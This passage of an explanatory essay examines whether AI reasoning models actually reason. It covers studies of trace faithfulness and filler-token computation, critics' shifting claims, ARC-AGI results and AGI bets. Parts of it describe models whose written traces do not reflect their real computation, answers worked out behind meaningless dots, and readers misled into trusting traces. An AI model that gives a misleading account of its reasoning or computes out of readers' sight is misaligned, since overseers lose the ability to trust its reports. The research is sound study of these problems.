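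Reinforcement learning provides better evidence that traces and answers are loosely connected. The team rewarded the networks only for correct paths, much as developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. On the maps with loops, the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On the mazes without loops, about 98% of the traces stayed valid, so the reward does not always make traces less valid.

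These networks had about 380 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The team reports largely consistent results from further training Qwen3 8B, a small language model, but warns that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. The experiment also shows only what a network can learn to do when trained on meaningless traces. That is not evidence that o3 or DeepSeek-R1, whose developers did not train them this way, make no use of what they write.

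The network solved 83% of mazes it had never seen, even though its traces were about other mazes and contained no information about the ones it was solving. It must have computed the paths somewhere other than in the content of its traces, so the results do not show that it failed to work them out.

### Steps that barely affect the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, examined the traces of language models as their developers had released them. They tested eleven open models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. To measure the effect of a step, they cut off the trace just after it, made the model answer at once, and noted how much probability it gave to the answer it had originally reached. Then they slightly changed the numbers in that step and measured again. They repeated both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed too.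 The score of a step is

½ ( |*p*₁ − *p*₂| + |*p*₃ − *p*₄| ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities with the step intact and changed, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are the same two probabilities after changes to the earlier steps. If changing a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 in the first case and from 0.3 to 0.1 in the second, the step scores 0.25.

The team called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Large models had fewer decorative steps on average, but the largest did not have the fewest. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and asked it to answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered its accuracy.

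A step can get a low score even if later steps depend on it. If a model has to answer right after an early step, its chance of reaching the final answer may be close to zero whether or not the step is correct. A step that successfully checks an earlier result can also score low because it doesn't change the answer. The removal test answers part of this objection by showing that the model can do without many of these steps. But people also write down more than they need, including lines they later cross out, and this doesn't show that they weren't reasoning.

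Changing the high-scoring steps changes the answer, so the model was using what it had written. The researchers could also push a model toward or away from using a particular step by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. These results suggest that only some lines of a trace record the computation that produced the answer.

Zhao and colleagues trained another model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on shortened versions of its own traces. They report in the abstract that this made its reasoning 66% shorter, but the token counts in the paper fell from 732 to 488, a reduction of a third. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%. The study covers some of the largest open models of 2026 but not the leading commercial ones, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces that the method needs.

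### Computation behind a row of dots

A trace can also consist of meaningless text. In 2022, LaMDA had gained nothing from writing dots before its answer, but Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a network can learn to benefit from them. They trained a small version of the Llama model, with 34 million parameters, on a matching task. Given a list of two-digit strings, it had to say whether the digits of any three of them sum to a multiple of ten in each position. In 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The network solved the task perfectly with a row of dots between question and answer, but failed without them.

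The dots help because the network runs a full computation for each token it reads, including the dots. It can add a different pair of numbers from the list at each dot, then use all the results when it answers. This works only if the partial results don't depend on one another. A fixed number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can carry out before it has to write down a result, and no reasonable number of dots removes that limit. Writing out the steps does remove it, because the network can read each result and use it in the next step. For long chains of dependent steps, some of the tokens must therefore carry information, though not necessarily in a form that people can read.

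Learning to use the dots was difficult. Pfau and colleagues had to include training examples that spelled out the separate sums, and training on examples in which each step depended on the last did not work. The 2024 result did not extend to Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, commercial models of the time, which gained nothing from dots on ordinary test questions.

Later work did find the effect in large models that nobody had trained for it. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between question and answer. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

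| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two known facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Sum of two known facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

The team tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, with its written reasoning suppressed. The paper also cites similar gains in commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts, for example, rose from 18% to 34% with 300 counting tokens. But a large Qwen 3 model gained only a little on one task and nothing on addition.

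The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the network's activity at each dot into the word or number it most resembled. A model asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, has to find 74 and 6 and then add them. In questions of this type, the first fact appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, the two facts were usually still present but the sum was missing. An automatic method recovered the intermediate values from the activity at the dots in 82% to 94% of cases.

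To test whether the network used these values, the team copied the activity at the dots from one question into another. The first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th among the model's candidates for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The model's answer therefore depends partly on the activity at the dots.

The experiment shows why critics cannot tell from a false or empty trace whether a model reasons. The visible text was a row of dots, yet the network reached its conclusion through intermediate steps, retrieving two facts and combining them. The steps were short and simple, and the paper's claim covers only tasks that divide cleanly into parts.

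The traces can also be accurate. When Brauer and colleagues let DeepSeek V3 write out its working on the chain of equations, each value appeared in the model's internal activity just before it wrote the value down.

Mondorf and colleagues found a more abstract structure in the models that solved their grid puzzles. They recorded the activity of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read the examples but before it had written anything. In the middle layers, puzzles that needed the same operation, such as moving or recoloring objects, produced more similar activity than puzzles that needed different ones in 73.4% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, so the activity partly reflected the operation each puzzle required. The team notes that this is only a correlation, because they did not test whether the model uses this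 structure to find its answers.

### Kambhampati's case against the name

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urged researchers to stop calling a model's intermediate tokens reasoning or thinking. The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They object, for example, to DeepSeek's developers presenting the moment when their model R1 wrote "aha" as a sudden insight, and argue that writing the word only added one token to the model's text. They also dispute that a longer trace means more effort. A network trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces for a grid with no walls, and in many cases reached its length limit.

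In place of reasoning, the group suggests treating a trace as an addition that the model makes to its own prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

P(solving *T* from *T* + *A*) > P(solving *T* from *T* alone).

Training teaches the model to write a suitable *A*, a string of tokens that need not mean anything to a reader. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that writing these tokens is like mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks they make the model more likely to find a good answer by approximate retrieval, a process he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

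This idea explains the shuffled mazes and the dots well. It is less convincing for the original chain-of-thought results, where written steps more than doubled LaMDA's score but dots did nothing. It is also less convincing for the steps in Zhao and colleagues' study whose numbers changed the answer. The formula does not distinguish mumbling from reasoning either, because a correct partial result also raises the chance of solving a problem. The group calls the idea speculative.

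The argument about "aha" has a similar weakness. The text so far determines everything the network computes next. But the dots were the same in every question, while the network's activity at the dots held partial results specific to each question. One more token can therefore add more new computation than a reader can see.

The position paper claims less than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues write that their main argument is about whether a trace leads to the solution in a logically interpretable way, not whether its tokens show human-like reasoning, which they consider hard to pin down. They allow that some traces may lead to the solution in this way, but their experiments are good evidence that a trace often need not do so. Kambhampati's view of what happens inside the models is a separate claim that experiments on traces cannot establish.

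### Open problems and OpenAI's reply

The unit distance proof of May 2026 shifted attention back to what the models can do. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that he would put the critical "scientific" papers of the previous summer in "big, big air quotes". He said talking about what the models can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. Asked whether Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had helped with the unit distance proof, he answered that the model reasons as a human would and that people don't use Lean when they reason.

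Two human experts wrote OpenAI's published summary of the chain of thought with the help of Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary may be more orderly than the original, and outsiders cannot use it to test whether the original chain of thought accurately reflected the model's computation.

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, so the proof's validity does not depend on that account. Quanta Magazine reported that the problem was solved but did not say who had checked the proof. Quanta's other examples involve more outside help or less clear novelty. Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems, so some of those results were already known. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean.

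A correct proof is a series of steps that each follow from earlier ones, which is what reasoning is supposed to produce. Kambhampati did not dispute the results, and said of the geometry proof, "We are in wondrous times." He objected to how the results were explained, and to a habit of claiming abilities early because they might turn out to be real, which he called investment rather than science. He argues that models do well in mathematics and programming because those answers can be checked, which gives developers a clear signal for training. A model then absorbs enough examples of what the steps look like to stitch together a plausible result, which someone or something can verify.

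In this account, a system that produces plausible but unreliable text can end up with correct proofs because a checker throws out the bad ones. If Bubeck is right that nothing outside the model checked the geometry proof as the model worked, the model must have rejected its own bad steps or made very few. Either would bring it close to what people mean by reasoning. But one proof does not show how often the model's attempts fail.

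Mitchell also begins with the successes, telling Quanta Magazine that the method works and improves accuracy. She added that the trace is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. These claims are compatible with a correct proof, and Bubeck's example doesn't refute them because it concerns the result rather than the trace.

### When the process matters

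Mitchell said that how much the process matters depends on the use. Her example was AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein shapes, which relies on statistical associations that nobody understands and is useful anyway. If a mathematician can check a proof, or a programmer can run the code, it is tolerable not to understand the process. But she also wants "the right answer for the right reason", so that people can trust the systems where checking is harder. Gemini's rule about sorting shapes shows why the reason matters, because it fit every example and then failed on the next grid.

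A reasoning trace seems to offer a way to check an answer that readers cannot verify themselves, so a false trace does harm. Kambhampati and colleagues report an experiment in which people who could not verify a model's answers trusted them more when they came with reasoning traces or summaries of them, whether the answers were right or wrong. The group recommends checking the solution itself. That advice holds even if the models do reason, since a sound reasoner can still write a misleading account of how it reached an answer.

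Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Tests can measure this reliability from a system's answers without settling what goes on inside it. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) collected many such tests in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They sort failures into those that come from the design of the models, those limited to one area, and those that appear after small changes to a question. They say they do not aim to settle whether language models reason like people.

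Marcus nevertheless presented the review as showing that the latest systems, including those sold as reasoning models, still have major problems with reasoning "everywhere they looked". He also disclosed that Noah Goodman, one of the review's authors, had worked at Marcus's first company. The review documents many failures, but it cannot show how often models fail, because it did not collect successes. People also make many of the same errors, such as judging the same facts differently when they are phrased differently, so these errors are poor evidence that models lack something people have, though they are good evidence that models are unreliable.

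The review is also a weak guide to the models of 2026. On theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, it reports that GPT-4 struggled with tests that are trivial for children, and that GPT-4o and o1-mini, both released in 2024, solve many of the standard tests but still fail easily when the tests are changed slightly. Only new tests can show whether the latest models have the same weakness.

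## Who changed their claim: the critics' public records compared

*Moving the goalposts* means changing what would count as success after a system has met the original standard. Testing whether critics did this requires comparing each person's statements with their own earlier ones, because the criticisms came from several people. The shift from the performance claim to the robustness claim and then to the process claim looks like moving the goalposts if it is read as one argument by one side.

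Showing that a critic moved the goalposts requires two dated statements from that critic, one that sets a standard and a stricter one adopted after a system met the first. Differences between two critics who never agreed on what reasoning is do not support the charge. The charge is also weak against a critic who replaces a test because it was flawed, especially if work on the replacement began before any system passed the original.

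### An old complaint and an old answer

The complaint that people keep redefining intelligence is older than language models. Computer scientists use the term "AI effect" for people's tendency to stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it. By November 2025, when Scientific American published *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the definition also mattered for business. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave it first use of OpenAI's technology in products until OpenAI declared that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually understood as a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). Under the version the companies signed that October, an expert panel has to verify any such declaration.

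The critics' usual answer is old too. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then misled themselves about what the parts did. He called such names wishful mnemonics and advised using the name "G0034" instead, then trying to convince someone that it implemented some part of understanding. Mitchell pointed a writer for Quanta Magazine to this idea in the summer of 2024, a few months before o1. So the critics did not invent the process claim to explain away the success of reasoning models, although most of the experiments on it came later.

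### Five records

| Critic | Before o1 (September 2024) | From o1 to the end of 2025 | 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Deep learning has no obvious way to make logical inferences (2012); GPT-3 learns only correlations between words (2020) | Models generalize within their training range and tend to break down outside it | Reasoning is still a core problem; GPT-6 Astra is a real advance, but nobody knows how robust it is | The emphasis, from a lack of ability to a lack of reliability; not the forecast |
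| Kambhampati | Language models cannot plan reliably and work by approximate retrieval | o1 is an approximate reasoner, far better at planning but costly and without guarantees | Reasoning models also work by approximate retrieval, and their traces should not be called reasoning | From performance to robustness and cost, then to process |
| Mitchell | A large gap in abstract reasoning separates AI from people (2023) | o3 is about as accurate as people on such puzzles, but more often uses unintended rules | Reasoning models work, but their traces may not be faithful | From performance to process |
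| Chollet | Language models cannot adapt to new kinds of task | o3 can, but is not AGI | His organization does not claim that Astra is AGI | Dropped the claim for reasoning models, kept his definition, replaced his test twice |
| Apple group | None as a group on this question | No genuine logical reasoning (October 2024); accuracy collapses on long puzzles (June 2025) | None found | To a narrower claim |

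Marcus helps make the critics' separate records look like one. In his 2026 post on the review of reasoning failures, he listed Kambhampati, Mitchell, Davis and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among many others who share his skepticism. In June 2025 he presented Apple's and Kambhampati's results as support for his own argument. When a critic adopts each new study by others as support and seldom returns to old examples that models have since solved, the public sees a single standard that keeps changing.

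The charge of changing standards fits Kambhampati better than Mitchell or the Apple group. His group added cost and guaranteed correctness to its standards after o1-preview did well on much of the group's 2022 planning test. But it also published the improvement within weeks of o1's release, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide that a standard had been met.

The bigger change is in how Kambhampati classifies the models. In 2024 his group set o1 apart as an approximate reasoner, but in 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models also work by approximate retrieval. This withdrew a concession, although his group had run new experiments on reasoning traces in between. He also said that training lets a model follow steps only up to an "inference horizon", which Apple's puzzles had exposed and newer models had extended unevenly. Like the claim about approximate retrieval, this one can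 be tested only if he makes it specific beforehand, by saying where a given model's horizon lies.

Mitchell changed her claim after her team found that o3 matched people's accuracy on puzzles given as text but used unintended rules more often. She did not dismiss that accuracy, since the first thing she told Quanta Magazine about reasoning models was that they work. It would therefore be unfair to accuse her of counting low accuracy against the models in 2023 but not counting high accuracy in their favor in 2025.

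The Apple group's first paper in this debate, *GSM-Symbolic*, came out a month after o1-preview and tested it, so the group had no pre-o1 standard to abandon. The group then narrowed its claim from a general inability to reason to a failure on puzzles past certain sizes, and softened its wording again in revision. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the puzzle results were simply wrong and came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. He said it would be interesting to revisit them but offered no new test. Apple did not make its researchers available to the magazine. All the researchers who spoke to it accepted that negative findings, especially on small open models, may not hold for the newest products.

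### Chollet's three tests

François Chollet's record is the easiest to check because he published each restatement as a test with scores. In 2019, as a researcher at Google, he argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task says little about intelligence, since a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how hard the new tasks are to generalize to. If a program needs a million games to play as well as a person does after a hundred, the two are equally skilled, but by this definition the program is much less intelligent, provided they started with the same knowledge.

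The definition came with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles are of the same kind as those in Mitchell's ConceptARC. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organization that now runs the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles.

| Version | What the solver does | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few grids | GPT-4o, 5% (2024) | o3, 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation (December 2024) |
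| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules | o3, 3.0% (May 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol, a reported 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Best model, 0.5% (at launch) | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own context management (September 2026) |

#### The first version and o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and by 2024 larger models had reached only 5%. Simple programs that tried many possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier. Chollet thought a language model stores millions of small programs, fetches the one that best matches the prompt, and applies it. He thought such a model could become very skilled wherever it had suitable training data, but could not combine what it had stored into a new program for a new task. This is a missing-ingredient claim, and it resembles Kambhampati's approximate retrieval.

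Then o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that OpenAI's new series of models had fixed the limitation. Few critics in this debate have conceded a point as plainly. He also wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating.

OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training. The score of 87.5% took about 172 times as much computation as the lower score. In both runs the model wrote about 56,000 tokens per attempt, but in the higher-scoring run it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle instead of 6, so the extra 12 points came from more attempts, not longer ones. ARC Prize later estimated that the cheaper run cost $26 per puzzle and the other $4,560. People solved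 such puzzles for about $5 each.

Chollet kept one part of his old claim, that progress needed a new idea. He wrote that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more computation. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating when he suggested that it searched through many possible chains of thought while another model judged which were promising. If he was right, OpenAI had added something that language models lacked. But if reasoning models are just language models with more specific training, as Kambhampati says, then training gave them something Chollet had thought such models could not have.

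Chollet's claim about size alone held up better. In 2025 The Decoder reported his argument that GPT-4.5, a much larger ordinary model, still scored only about 10%, compared with more than 95% for people. In the abstract of his talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he begins by stating that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This claim is narrower than one about all language models, and o3's success does not contradict it.

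#### The second version

Chollet also wrote in December 2024 that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the upcoming ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

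o3 scored 3.0% on the second version of the ARC benchmark, which came out in 2025. The prediction was correct, although the o3 that OpenAI had released by then was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December 2024.

ARC Prize had been working on the second version of its test since 2022, well before o3 passed the first version and accusers complained about the timing of the replacement. The first version had already lost much of its value because a large combination of low-compute programs from a public competition could score 81% on its private puzzles. Chollet had also said repeatedly during 2024 that passing the test would not amount to AGI.

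The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 is a panel's result and does not confirm Chollet's 95%. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle is solvable without special training, but a single person might still have failed many of them.

#### The third version and Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize first counted how many actions about 500 members of the public needed, as a baseline for scoring AI. An AI that wins after thousands of random attempts therefore scores badly. This brings the test closer to the 2019 definition, which centered on efficiency.

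When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI complained about the test conditions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With OpenAI's own setup, which kept the model's reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

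When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard arrangement, which is the same for every company and lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% in one that preserves its hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard arrangement. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in about two months.

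Astra's score depended more on how its earlier work was kept than on how long it thought. With reasoning turned off, it scored 96.7% under OpenAI's arrangement, 34 points more than its best score under the standard one. People in the human tests could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so preserving a model's reasoning seems no more of an unfair advantage than a player's memory. The standard arrangement is still the better way to compare companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it. The test conditions changed in the developers' favor for a stated reason, and ARC Prize kept the old score beside the new one.

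ARC Prize also reported that one of its own predictions had failed. Before launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. Under OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline leaves out people who gave up on a level, so Astra was compared with relatively successful players.

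That is a large part of what Chollet asked for in his 2019 definition. ARC Prize still says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

So far the tests have changed, with advance warning, but the definition has not. The next version may depart from that definition. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, and ordinary people do not find either easy. Failing such a test would not show that models fall short of the standard Chollet gave in 2024, and claiming that it did would be moving the goalposts.

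### Marcus's predictions and bets

Marcus has put dates and money on some of his claims, which makes them easier to judge than his general statements. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to a bet over his expectation that AGI would arrive by 2029 (*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*). Musk did not accept.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks:

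- follow a new film, including when to laugh
- read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the text
- write short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code to a plain-language request
- write Pulitzer-caliber books
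- write Oscar-caliber screenplays
- make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
- turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage needs a better than 91% chance of winning to come out ahead on average. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet mostly decides who picks the charity. Judges accepted by both men will decide the outcome, and they may count a task as done if a system could do it at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried.

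An early copy of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, shows that 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed earlier would come about before 2030. They evidently thought the bet with Brundage was much harder for AI than Marcus's earlier list.

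How the predictions stand in October 2026:

| Prediction | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI (offer to Musk) | 2029 | Not accepted; date not reached |
| No single system does more than four of the ten tasks | End of 2025 | Held, by Marcus's own later count |
| AI does fewer than eight of the ten tasks | End of 2027 | Open |
| "Pure" language models still make stupid errors | 2029 | Open |

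The second entry comes from *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts. In September 2026 Marcus estimated that Astra might satisfy one or two of the ten tasks, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. If Astra does no more than that, the weaker systems of 2025 can hardly have done more than four. But Marcus is a party to the bet, and he gave the estimate three days after Astra's release. On release day he had written that enthusiasts got an early look at the model and skeptics did not. Given its results on ARC-AGI-3, Astra seems close to doing at least one task, learning a new video game, although the bet asks for almost any game and ARC's games are small and simple.

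The last prediction is the hardest to settle. On the betting site Manifold, the market *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gives it about even odds, and its wording includes the caveat that alternative architectures may do better. Someone would have to decide whether a model trained by reinforcement learning, or one that writes and runs its own code, is still a pure language model. Unless Marcus says beforehand which systems count, a reliable system in 2029 could be ruled out as not a pure language model.

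Marcus's reaction to Astra raises the same difficulty. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra a genuine advance and said it was extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world. He was referring to the notes Astra wrote during ARC's games, in its own compact notation for objects, rules and plans. ARC Prize describes the notation as an improvised shorthand, not a full programming language.

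Astra's notes are some evidence for Marcus's old argument that intelligent systems need to manipulate symbols. But if Astra learned the notation in training, his forecast that more scale and data would not supply this ability was wrong. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how the system works, and for that reason he cannot yet claim that Astra vindicates his forecast.

### Whether Marcus raised the bar

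The most specific accusation against Marcus is in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, which says that he helped develop a published definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The 2025 definition describes an AI with the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

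The criticism gets the order of events wrong, since the ten tasks date from 2024 and the definition from 2025. The rest of it has some force. Marcus and Brundage wrote that only four of the tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults. Two need expert ability, and four push the limits of the most capable people. A system that could do everything expected of an ordinary adult, a lawyer and a programmer would therefore score six and lose the bet. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) presented the list as a concrete account of what a well-educated adult can do, but it includes writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which such a person could not be expected to do.

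Marcus and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they did not claim that completing fewer would show its absence. Using the list to measure Astra in September 2026 turned a sufficient standard into a required one. Still, if Marcus's count of one or two is right, Astra also misses at least two of the four ordinary tasks and would fall short of the easier standard. The disagreement is then about the facts, and testing Astra on those four tasks would do more to settle it than arguing about definitions.

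Another change helped Brundage's side of the bet. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that rely on results already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics, or that can be traced back to them with a little extra reading. A system now has to convert 20 out of 20 such papers. The two published the change with the bet.

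Marcus's broader claim has moved less. His 2026 statement that reasoning is still a core problem is weaker than his 2020 statement about correlations "and nothing more", because a system can have a problem with reasoning and still do some. He and Davis also gave models credit for the 2025 Olympiad medals, which they said successful mathematicians might list on their CVs for life. His older writing already stressed reliability, though, so the accusation that he abandoned an absolute claim is better supported than the accusation that he invented a new standard.

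### The 2026 exchange in Nature

The charge reached a scientific journal in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. According to Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the University of California San Diego, the four work there in the humanities, social sciences and data science. They assumed that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees, so a system can have it without matching the best person at every task. They called theories that "retreat before each new success" a dogmatic commitment to skepticism.

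This is a sound rule for judging theories, since a critic who always predicts failure just beyond what models can do today will never be proved wrong or say anything informative. But it applies to a single theory held by the same people over time. It counts against Kambhampati's theory that language models do approximate retrieval, if he keeps extending it. It doesn't count against Chollet, who said in advance what would show his views to be wrong and changed them when it happened.

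In their reply, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued that Chen's side had changed the standard for AGI. They wrote in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their journal reply, that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They cited a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which makes intelligence an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and the 2025 definition that Marcus had helped with. They said others had more recently replaced this meaning with high scores on standard tests, or with the ability to do a large share of economically useful work, often when they had a commercial reason to do so.

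The critics' historical point is fair. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence does require more than a set of test scores, and a system can do well on tests that resemble its training data and badly elsewhere. The critics' example of a test that is easy to game was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The makers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman said it had passed, but it relied on conversational tricks.

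Their other main argument is that very different processes can produce the same behavior. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason abstractly. In a recent comparison, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but stayed confident where people withheld judgment because they had little evidence. In a summary quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro listed overlooking this point as one of three faults in the claims of AGI, along with changing the definition and confusing test scores with an ability to handle novelty.

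This argument fits badly with the first one. Legg and Hutter define intelligence only by what an agent achieves, so a system that achieved its goals in as many environments as a person would count as intelligent whatever went on inside it. The pigeons fail because their skill does not extend beyond sorting pictures, and the models that judged news sources gave confident answers where confidence was not justified. Both are faults of behavior that a broad enough test would reveal. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' case would be stronger if it rested on robustness alone.

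Some of their evidence was also old by February 2026. They cited two 2023 analyses, which predate the first reasoning models, for the claim that the best systems can reliably do only a small share of the tasks in a typical job. They also cited an economic forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Companies may be slow to use a capable system, so weak economic effects are poor evidence of what it can do.

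### Standards on the other side

Those who say that AGI has arrived have changed their standards too. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had arrived. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* described his definition as an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, even if the app is popular only briefly. Huang also said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

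In September Huang again said that AGI had been reached, this time because of Astra, but he gave neither a definition nor further evidence. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim, and wrote that declaring AGI without first defining it muddies the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in the spring that he was 70 to 80% of the way to AGI. At Astra's launch he said he personally believed it had been reached, but left it to users to decide.

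Forrester wrote down its criteria in August 2025, before most of these announcements, and in 2026 applied them to a system it called "just barely competent". Forrester's standard is lower than Marcus's, but it did not change. Huang's March definition would have been easy to check. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra might in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that the idea is hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it.

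## How to test a claim that an ingredient is missing

Critics could have avoided many of the disputes over moved goalposts by writing down beforehand which result would count as success. That is harder for a claim that an ingredient is missing than for most claims, because researchers can't observe the ingredient directly. They see only failures, which can have other causes. The cases since 2022 show what a test needs for its failures to count as evidence.

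### Saying what the ingredient is

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott advised programmers to replace flattering names with neutral ones, such as G0034. The same advice works for critics. "Language models lack reasoning" becomes "language models lack G0034", which nobody can test until the critic says what G0034 does. "Pattern matching" has the same problem when a researcher uses it for whatever produced a wrong answer.

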